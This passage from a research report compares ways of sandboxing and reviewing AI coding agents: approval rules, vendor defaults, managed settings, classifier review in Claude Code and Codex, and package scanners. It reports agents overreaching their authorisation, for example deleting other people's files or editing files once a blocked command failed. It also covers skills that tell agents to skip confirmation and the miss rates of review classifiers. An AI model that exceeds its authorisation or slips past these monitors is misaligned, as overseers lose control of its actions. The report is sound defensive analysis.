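One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

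| | Approval of every action | Model review first | User's own rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

People who set rules in advance had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because setting them took time. They might save time on a longer job, since people set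 them only once.

The middle column is weak evidence about automated review in general because the model in that group could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. People made every refusal, whereas Claude Code's classifier can block an action itself.

The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. In this group, the assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through, while "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants explicitly approved 133 of these, which made up nine in ten of the acts that went ahead.

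The reason they approved so many is less clear. Some of the difference in approval rates could be due to selection, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But selection can't explain the weaker protection overall. Even counting the actions that rules settled automatically, the group let through 60.4% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% for those asked to approve every action.

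Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like a precaution in itself and made people less careful later, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. During the simulation, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received about things they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

Three of the four categories were also too broad for a firm rule. The assistant had to spend money on an airport ride, for example, but not on a lounge pass. "Never" rules blocked 11 actions that the jobs required. For private information, though, both access attempts were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any required action. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for this category, which was reasonable because they didn't know what the assistant would later try to read.

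Assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited some extra people only for the group with rules. Excluding them leaves a similar gap of 25.0 points compared with approving every action, but only 16 people in the group with rules. The scenario also involved no real money or data, and some of the overreach was trivial. All 31 people with rules who were asked to approve a call to the airport did so. Without that action, the gap in approval rates is larger, at 61% against 32%.

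People asked to approve each action in this experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The participants and actions were very different, but the prompts in this experiment described each action in ordinary words, and seven of the 18 were for actions that overreached. Bad requests may be easier to notice when they are common and clearly described.

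A firm rule also needs a way to sort actions into the right categories. Yan built a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 sorts them using each tool's name and description, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. These were ordinary tools, and the error rate could be higher if someone deliberately wrote a misleading description.

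A developer could easily make the same mistake with isolation levels, although the experiment didn't involve them. A rule such as "ask me before running unfamiliar code outside a microVM" leaves the decision to a moment when the developer wants to get on with the work. If the rule is instead to always run such code in a microVM, the developer makes the decision in advance.

### How vendors choose for the user

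Vendors' rules are more decisive, but few depend on whether the code might be hostile. As of June 2026, Codex checks at startup whether a version control program such as Git keeps a history of the folder's files. If so, OpenAI recommends a mode in which the agent can edit files and run commands in the folder without asking. Otherwise, it recommends a read-only mode.

The proxy for risk here is how easily the user could undo a mistake. That makes sense for agent error, since a developer can restore an earlier version of a file the agent ruined. But it is misleading for hostile code, because a freshly cloned repository is already under version control. A stranger's project therefore gets the looser mode, while a folder of family photos gets the stricter one. Codex's closed network and trust check still give the developer some protection. By September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its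 permissions guide, recommended the looser mode as the starting point for most tasks.

Claude Code's documentation has a table that matches the user's goal to an isolation method. Anthropic suggests the process sandbox for reducing prompts during everyday work. For unattended work, it suggests a container, a virtual machine or the wrapper that sandboxes the whole agent. Other rows cover teams that want a standard environment, users with no local set-up and developers on Windows.

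The table's main proxy for risk is how closely the user will be watching. This is reasonable, because nobody is there to interrupt an unattended agent. But no row accounts for where the code came from or which credentials are on the machine. A developer who wants fewer prompts while trying out a stranger's repository would end up with the process sandbox, which by default lets an install script read most of the disk. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine when a company's security policy requires a separate kernel, which leaves the judgement about risk to whoever wrote the policy.

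Claude Code's auto mode also relies on a rule fixed in advance. Anthropic explains that the classifier trusts the working folder and its remotes, the outside copies of the repository that Git is set up to exchange changes with, but not a remote that somebody adds or redirects during the session. The rule therefore uses what was configured at the start as a proxy for what can be trusted, which suits a company project whose remote is the company's own server. In a fresh clone of a stranger's repository, however, the remote is normally that repository, so the classifier starts out trusting a destination that the stranger controls.

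Restricted modes use the user's previous answer about whether to trust a folder as the proxy. VS Code's version, described earlier, disables agents in an untrusted folder. CoCo Desktop, an agent application from the data company Snowflake, goes further by blocking the agent from the folder's files and keeping the project's hooks, helper programs, skills and written instructions off until the user trusts the folder, according to Snowflake's *Security*.

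This is a good default because the folder stays restricted if the user forgets to decide. It fails when the user trusts a folder just to make the agent work. It can also fail after a sound decision, because a safe project can later receive a malicious update, and a tool that saved the user's first answer won't prompt them again.

### Minimums that users cannot lower

Administrators can prevent some of these mistakes by ruling out the loosest settings for everyone. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which return the next time Codex starts. The limits OpenAI sets for its own staff are requirements. If a user asks for a forbidden setting, such as unrestricted access, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies them. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* makes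 a similar distinction and describes defaults as "suggestions, not enforcement".

Requirements can also differ between groups of users and between machines. A company could limit laptops to reading but allow writing on dedicated development machines. The proxies here are the user's role and the computer's name, which give some information about L but none about the task. An engineer in a trusted group therefore gets the same limits when working on the company's code as when trying a repository from a stranger's message. OpenAI also warns against treating the computer's name as proof of which machine it is.

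Group rules can also leave gaps. If a user belongs to two groups with separate rules, Codex applies only the first match and ignores the second, even for settings that the first doesn't mention. If an administrator restricts isolation for one group and approvals for another, someone in both groups gets only one of those restrictions.

A more serious weakness is that Codex can run without the centrally managed requirements. It normally downloads them or uses a stored copy, but if the download fails and it has no valid copy, it continues without them. Requirements the company has installed on the machine still apply, so a company should keep the ones it always needs enforced there.

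How much an administrator can enforce also depends on the isolation method. Anthropic says the process sandbox is the only method Claude Code can enforce itself. A company can put a standard container in every repository, but developers can still start Claude Code outside it unless the company's device-management software stops them.

Administrators should also test whether a setting works. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warned in April 2026 that the agent could read almost anything on a computer, although OpenAI's documentation described this access as configurable. OpenAI's June documentation describes how to stop the agent from reading chosen files, so the problem may have been fixed. But on Windows the block still covered only the agent's own file tools, not the shell commands it runs.

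NVIDIA's red team proposes combining firm minimums with some freedom for users. Its scheme has four tiers:

1. The company blocks access to critical files outside the workspace, and neither a user's allow rule nor an approval can lift the block.
2. The agent can read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions cover what particular jobs need, such as reading one key.
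4. Everything else is forbidden unless the user approves it case by case.

NVIDIA adds that tools should never remember an approval, because an attacker could later exploit a permission that the user granted for a good reason. This advice conflicts with the "don't ask again" option that many Claude Code users have chosen, and following it would bring back some of the prompts that people stop reading. The scheme therefore depends on the first three tiers settling nearly every request.

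A minimum is easiest to justify when it disrupts little work and prevents a large loss. Hardly any task needs to read every SSH key on a laptop, so blocking this for the whole company is worthwhile even if hostile code is very rare. Requiring a microVM for every task is harder to justify, since it also slows down the many tasks that involve only the company's own code. New features can also undermine a minimum that lists only what is forbidden. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a safer approach, in which administrators list the permission profiles that users may select and Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

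### Choosing isolation by a file's origin

Microsoft Office has long used a file's origin as a proxy for risk, but these agents' rules do not. Microsoft's *Plan Protected View settings for Office 2010* describes a restricted environment in which people can examine a file before opening it for editing. Whether a file opens there depends largely on where it came from, so nobody has to judge the individual document first. Microsoft's *Protected View* lists files from the internet and other potentially unsafe locations, as well as Outlook attachments, among those that can open there.

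The user can end Protected View with one click on "Enable Editing", which makes the file a Trusted Document that opens normally from then on. Microsoft advises doing this only if the user is confident about the file and its source. Protected View had postponed that judgement, and the user now has to make it while wanting to edit the document.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how often people click the button, and independent figures are hard to find. Some organisations consider the protection a nuisance. UW-Platteville's *Microsoft Office*, a university help page, tells users how to turn it off for whole categories of files so they don't have to enable editing each time. One help page can't show how common this is, but it does show that people can permanently exempt files from a cautious default.

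Administrators can take the choice away from users. Microsoft's *Set up a safe environment to open files by using Protected View* describes a setting that opens chosen file types only in Protected View, with editing disabled. The Safe Documents feature keeps users there until a security scan has finished, but Microsoft lets them enable editing if the scan fails, for instance because of a network problem. Like Codex without its downloaded requirements, the feature stops enforcing its restriction when a connection fails, which may be when an administrator would want it enforced.

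Coding agents could easily copy the basic idea. A cloned repository normally records the address it came from, so a tool could check that address against a list of the company's own repositories and open any that aren't listed at a stricter isolation level. The developer wouldn't have to judge the code, and an attacker couldn't get a repository onto the list by buying stars.

The comparison is limited because a read-only view is enough for many people opening a document, but a developer who wants to test a repository has to run it. A closer model is Application Guard, a later Office feature that opened untrusted files in a container isolated by hardware virtualisation. Microsoft explained that users could edit, print and save files inside the container, so they had less reason to remove the protection.

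Origin also fails as a proxy for risk when a trusted source delivers malicious code. The malicious Red Hat packages came from Red Hat's official channel, and a company's own repository can install a compromised package like axios. An origin rule would have to cover every package a project installs, not just the repository, and would still miss an attack through an approved publisher.

### Rules that come with the code

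Some rules come from people who know nothing about the user's machine. A repository can contain settings for the agent that will work on it. Anthropic doesn't let these settings start Claude Code in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses prompts. But they can start it in a mode in which the agent edits and deletes files in the project without asking, and in terminal sessions they override the mode in the user's own settings. A user who prefers to approve every edit can still select that mode when starting the session, but has to know that the project's settings might have changed it.

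Skills often contain rules too. About one in seventeen of the skills that Sanko and Tian studied loosened human oversight. About a third of the loosening instructions used options that suppress a program's own prompts or checks. Another 27.4% told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16.0% told it to keep going where it might otherwise have stopped. Among the most widely copied instructions, the most common type told the agent to act without telling the user.

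The people who wrote these skills probably had a particular setting in mind, such as an automated test machine that nobody watches and that holds nothing valuable. The instruction may be sensible there, but it isn't on a laptop with production credentials. Most such instructions don't say where they apply. Sanko and Tian suggest that skill writers add a short condition saying so, and that vendors warn users when they install a skill without one.

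Instructions that tighten oversight are more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills. But loosening instructions are concentrated in skills that can do more harm. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, but were no more likely than others to contain a tightening one. About 12,500 skills, or fewer than one in a hundred, combined a loosening instruction with administrator rights, destructive commands or code that runs as soon as it is downloaded.

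Users don't seem to correct these rules. Skills from popular repositories were no less likely to loosen oversight than those from less popular ones, and 93.4% of edited copies left the original's oversight instructions unchanged. Sanko and Tian studied what skills contain but not whether agents obey them, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. They probably also undercounted the instructions that loosen oversight, because their search phrases found only about a third of those in a small random sample.

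Security scanners offer limited help because they look for malicious skills. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners, using GPT-5.4 for part of the analysis. The better one caught 46% of the loosening instructions, but only 27% of its warnings were correct, and nearly a quarter of its warnings were about instructions that tightened oversight. When they asked GPT-5.4 directly whether each instruction loosened human control, it caught 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

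## Letting a model judge the risk

A model, unlike a rule written in advance, can consider the particular code or command just before it runs. Models can do three jobs. The agent doing the work may notice a danger nobody asked it to look for, a separate classifier may review each action, or a scanner may judge a package's code before anyone installs it. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, because each uses different information to answer a different question.

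### Whether agents check what they install

Software projects can publish evidence of where a release came from, such as a digital signature, which identifies who produced it, or a build attestation, which is a signed record of the source code and build system used to produce it. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether coding agents look at such evidence when they install software.

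Shan made nine copies of each of six real research projects. Five of the nine contained valid evidence of one or more kinds, two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, one reproduced contradictions in the project's own records, and one was unchanged. Shan registered a plan for the study, then asked three models to install these copies in 1,920 trials. Shan scored the trials from the containers' logs and ignored the agents' own accounts.

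In 8 of the 1,344 trials that included the evidence (0.6%), the agents opened some of it before deciding whether to install. No agent ever ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so none could have caught the wrong issuers.

Using a more expensive model didn't help. Claude Sonnet 5, which cost about $0.10 a trial, accounted for every case in the main study. In a smaller supplement, Claude Fable 5 cost about $1.00 a trial and opened nothing in 50 trials, although it declined to install the software in six of them. Making agents request approval before each command didn't help either, but a script approved every request, so the study didn't test what a human reviewer would have added.

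Shan didn't plant any malicious code, and an agent might still recognise a hostile script if it read one. The containers also had no internet access, which made most installations fail and may have discouraged checking. But a developer can't rely on an agent to check, and checking isn't always enough, since agents tested on risky skills sometimes identified the danger and went ahead anyway. Shan concludes that the software running the agent should verify packages itself, which would at least ensure that the check happens every time.

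### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode gives the job of spotting danger to a separate model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview, intended as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Each action goes through these steps:

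1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, and a matching rule usually settles the matter. But auto mode sets aside any allow rule that would permit almost any command, such as one covering all Python programs, until the user leaves the mode.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows actions that only read, as well as edits to files in the working folder, apart from certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
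4. If the first check flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case before giving a final answer.
5. If the answer is to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. It also removes the results of tool calls, so text planted in a file or web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans those results for prompt injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

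Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user agrees to them. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In one case at the company, auto mode blocked an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

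Users can override other blocks by giving explicit consent. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and force-pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared branch. To allow a force-push, the user has to name the branch, not just give the agent general permission to force-push.

The defaults are less protective for someone trying out an unfamiliar repository. Auto mode blocks commands that download code and run it immediately, but it allows the agent to install any packages the project declares. The classifier reviews the install command but not the packages' contents, so a malicious package could easily get through. Narrow allow rules also stay in force, including one for `npm test`, which runs whatever the repository defines as a test.

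After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. This stops an agent from trying one workaround after another, but it also hands the decision to people just when the agent has repeatedly attempted something suspicious. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. People might be more alert after a run of blocks, but nobody seems to have tested this. In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve the blocked action, so the agent skips it and continues with the rest of its work.

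If the classifier doesn't return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action. This is safer than its sandbox's default, which is to run commands without isolation when the sandbox can't start.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the whole process on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found a false alarm rate of 0.4%, compared with 8.5% for the quick first check alone. The second check removes most false alarms, but it also allows more dangerous actions. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that the classifier allowed) rose from 6.6% after the first check to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the whole process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

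In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite a branch's history.

At a 0.4% false alarm rate, an agent that takes 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 actions.

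Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

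That result includes attacks Anthropic had been able to study, so it may overstate the improvement. After it was strengthened, the classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, the rate would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

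In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm was also less common with auto mode than with manual approval (2.4% versus 6.3%), although users chose their own mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This evidence, like the experiment with testers, is open to the objection that it comes from Anthropic and a company working with it. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and let Apollo keep some attacks secret, which makes the results more credible but doesn't make them representative. Anthropic's employees may write clearer requests than other users, and Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic.

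### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that judges requests by OpenAI's Codex to act outside its sandbox. This reviewer does not check actions that the sandbox already allows. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it replaces the person who answers the requests and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. But a command runs outside the sandbox once the reviewer approves it, so a model is in effect choosing a looser isolation level for that command.

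In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Trębacz and colleagues also found that Auto-review accepted 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This suggests a false alarm rate of at most 0.9%, since users approve some dangerous requests that Auto-review may have been right to refuse. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections in a test of three types of attack, including theft of secrets, but 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletion and data tampering. The researchers consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

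These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which comes from actions agents really attempted. Anthropic's classifier also did better on invented cases, missing 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their own testers misled Auto-review, and that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

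The perfect score is almost no evidence that the classifier helped, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attacks, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

The test is more informative about Codex. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review mode cut the rate by about 69%. The sandbox may account for some of the reduction, because full access removes that too. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, and the test didn't include the protections built into either company's browser tools.

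### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on harder tasks. Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Each request had a clear goal, but the researchers deliberately left out details such as exactly which items the agent could change.

Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because edits to files in the project folder never reached the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for a job, it often got the same effect by editing a file.

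The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Because it blocked both kinds at about the same rate, a block on these tasks gave no useful indication of whether an action was authorised. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the requests they tested were so different from ordinary traffic.

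Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Alibaba's similar agent, Qwen Code. The products' checkers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The samples were small, with only 24 such actions for Claude Code. Codex normally allows changes inside its sandbox without review, but the researchers made it review them.

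Most of these errors had the same cause. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent tried to delete someone else's files, and the checker approved.

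The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, and resubmitted the same actions to the checkers. The table compares these results with those from resubmitting the actions under the original requests.

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
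| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original test was arguably unfair because no judge could have known the missing rules, though a cautious reviewer could still have blocked a deletion whose limits were unclear. Anthropic says its classifier should treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it gives the example of a vague request to clean up old branches. The high miss rates suggest that the classifier doesn't follow this principle consistently.

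It is also unclear whether users would supply the missing sentence. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so each was complete and correct, and they didn't test partial or mistaken descriptions. A developer who forgets to mention that some files belong to a colleague will probably also leave this out when describing the limits.

Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's and Qwen Code's checkers missed slightly more unauthorised actions with one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The number of authorised actions it blocked in a separate set of 224 rose from 23 to 134.

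### Commands that hide their effects

Sometimes the request is clear but the command's effect isn't. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of an agent that runs a clean-up routine before rebuilding a project. In one project the routine deletes temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command is the same in both, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

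Caper, the paper's system, runs a command on trial, gives an approver a short report of what the command did, and restores the earlier state if the approver objects. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked the necessary command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

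One of those six systems was auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results don't measure Anthropic's product as users receive it. Caper can undo changes inside the container but can't recall data that has already left, so the researchers disabled the network during the trial runs.

Extra information doesn't help a model judge risk if it lacks the relevant rule. For example, seeing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the model also has the rule that colleagues' files are off limits. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the same unauthorised actions, using the same procedure. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of the actions overall, and 62% when they could also read the results of earlier tool calls. When the requests stated the limits, the miss rate fell to 9% without those results and 2% with them.

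### When the agent and its judge make the same mistake

A second model adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1 action in 100. If the classifier misses 7% of these, as it did with Apollo's attacks, about 7 in every 10,000 actions will be harmful and get through. That number rises to 17 with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic found for real mistakes, and to 54 with the 54% that Yang and colleagues found for Claude Code on ambiguous requests. The relevant miss rate is the one for the agent's real mistakes, which may be much harder to catch than invented attacks.

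Vendors try to keep the two judgements separate. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. In a test where the classifier saw them along with the tool results, it did worse on the real mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

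Separating the checker from the agent can't fix an omission in the request, because both receive the same request. Using a different model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem either. Codex did this and approved an even larger share of unauthorised actions than Qwen Code, which used the same model for both roles. The choice of model does matter, since the miss rate under the original requests in the common procedure ranged from 29% to 87% depending on the model. But even the setting that best distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

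The best evidence that the two can also improve together comes from complete reruns of the tasks. When the requests stated the limits, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs, so the checkers had nothing to catch.

### Scanning packages before they run

A package scanner fills one gap in these reviews by examining the code that an ordinary installation command would bring in. But harmless and malicious packages use many of the same functions. For example, a program has to start other programs both to run a build script and to give an attacker control of the machine. A scanner therefore has to infer what the code is for, as well as what it can do.

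*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. IntelGuard, which uses a language model, had the best overall results. It caught 93.82% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 108 of the harmless ones, or about 1.5%. GuardDog, which looks for suspicious patterns in the code, caught 89.92% and wrongly flagged about 2.5%. The static version of Packj caught 98.69%, but it also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages, or about 86%.

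SocketAI used the same language model as IntelGuard but caught only 44.41% of the malicious packages, so the choice of model wasn't decisive. IntelGuard retrieves examples of known malicious code for the model to compare with the package. SocketAI has the model judge the code without examples and then challenge its own conclusions, which often led it to reject correct findings.

Speed also matters to a developer waiting to start work. GuardDog took an average of 2.55 seconds per package and SocketAI took 146 seconds. For a task with 80 packages, scanning would take about three and a half minutes with GuardDog and more than three hours with SocketAI, unless the developer scans several packages at once or reuses earlier results.

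### Why most alarms are false

Nearly half the packages in that comparison were malicious, compared with about 1 in 1,000 of those that Montaruli and colleagues scanned on PyPI. This greatly changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of packages that are malicious, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

`(p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)`

If 100 out of 100,000 packages were malicious, IntelGuard would catch about 94 of them, but its false alarm rate of 1.48% on harmless packages would produce about 1,480 false alarms. Only 94 of the 1,574 alarms, or 6%, would be correct. In the comparison, 98% of its alarms were correct, and the difference is entirely due to malicious packages being rarer here.

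| Scanner | Malicious packages caught, out of 100 | False alarms among 99,900 harmless packages | Share of alarms that are correct |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| IntelGuard | 94 | 1,480 | 6% |
| GuardDog | 90 | 2,454 | 4% |
| Packj, static version | 99 | 85,453 | 0.1% |
| Imaginary scanner with IntelGuard's catch rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate | 94 | 100 | 48% |

The real results might be somewhat better, because the harmless packages in the comparison were popular, and popular packages tend to cause more false alarms. Malicious packages may also be more common than 1 in 1,000. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found 113 among 64,348 new PyPI packages, or about 1 in 570. At that rate, 90% of IntelGuard's alarms would still be false.

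A very low false alarm rate is achievable. Montaruli and colleagues tuned their detector to a rate of 0.1% for PyPI, where it raised an average of 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 correct ones a day. Slightly more than half its alarms were correct, which is close to the last row of the table. A person could easily check four or five packages a day. PyPI dropped its own earlier scanner after two years because it raised too many false alarms.

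A lower false alarm rate usually means missing more malicious packages, and nobody knows how many the detector missed on PyPI. A company with fewer packages to check can accept a higher rate because it has fewer false alarms to review. In a second trial, Montaruli and colleagues set the detector for a 10% false alarm rate and ran it on 1,596 packages used by a large software company. It raised 1.24 false alarms a day, which would take a few minutes to review.

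An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. In the example, an alarm from IntelGuard raises the chance that a package is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 17. That may be a good reason to choose a tighter isolation level, even though it is weak grounds for accusing the package's author.

A clean scan may not justify a weaker sandbox, even when the scanner looks very accurate. If IntelGuard raises no alarm, the chance that the package is malicious falls to about 1 in 16,000, which is still slightly above the 1 in 17,000 threshold in the earlier microVM example. If a task installs 80 such packages, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 1 in 200. Most tasks use established packages, which are safer than the ones in this calculation.

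Catch rates also fall as attackers change their methods. Gao and colleagues trained several detectors on malicious packages from 2021 and 2022. One caught 80.3% of malicious packages from those years but only 53.4% of the ones from 2024. Attackers could also try harder to hide, since 80.3% of the malicious npm packages in the comparison used no known technique for evading detection. Montaruli and colleagues disguised malicious packages and got them past several existing detectors 87.42% of the time.

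## Turning a risk judgement into an isolation level

Neither a scanner's alarm nor a classifier's verdict on a command specifies an isolation level. Most deployed classifiers only allow or block an action, whereas someone choosing an isolation level must decide how tightly to confine a task that will probably run either way.

Codex's reviewer grades requests as low, medium, high or critical risk. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), low- and medium-risk requests can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk requests need enough authorisation from the user, and critical-risk requests never go ahead. The four grades therefore lead to only two outcomes, allowing or blocking the request. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, compare Cursor's classifier to a dial instead of a switch, but its final decision is also to allow or block. Cursor decides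 whether to sandbox a command based on what the command needs, not how risky it is.

Many more false alarms are tolerable when a judge picks isolation levels than when it blocks actions, because a harmless task sent to the microVM still gets done. Suppose a more cautious setting raised a judge's catch rate from 89% to 99% and its false alarm rate from 5% to 50%. Few people would accept a tool that blocked half their harmless commands. In the earlier microVM example, where the stronger level costs an extra $2 and prevents $34,000 of loss on a hostile task, the additional false alarms would cost 90 cents per task on average. The cautious setting would be worthwhile if 1 task in 1,000 were hostile, because the additional catches would prevent an average of $3.40 of loss per task, but not if 1 in 10,000 were, because they would prevent only 34 cents.

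### What the products do now

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that none of the 21 agent products they had examined used risk-adaptive screening, which asks for confirmation only when an action seems risky. This was barely true even then, since their survey ended in April and Anthropic had described its version, auto mode, in March. Trębacz and colleagues announced on 30 April that OpenAI had released its version, Auto-review, the week before. Cursor made its version the recommended default on 29 May, and Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August.

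These products now screen actions by risk, but none of them chooses an isolation level for a whole task. The environments to choose from already exist. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that can run commands in six kinds of environment, including the user's own machine, a Docker container and remote services. The environment is set through configuration, so the missing part is something that chooses it by risk.

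### Assigning a level during planning

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, propose choosing the isolation level while the agent plans its work. In their design, one model writes a complete plan and a separate component carries it out. Each step gets a role, which determines its tools and isolation level. A step with the role CodeExecutor always runs in a Docker container, while a ReportReader might run directly on the machine with read-only access. This avoids the overhead of a container when a step only extracts or summarises information.

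The planner finishes before the agent reads any outside material, so text planted in a web page can't cause it to assign a less restricted role. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend that an expert check the plan in high-stakes work, and that check would be a good time to correct a role.

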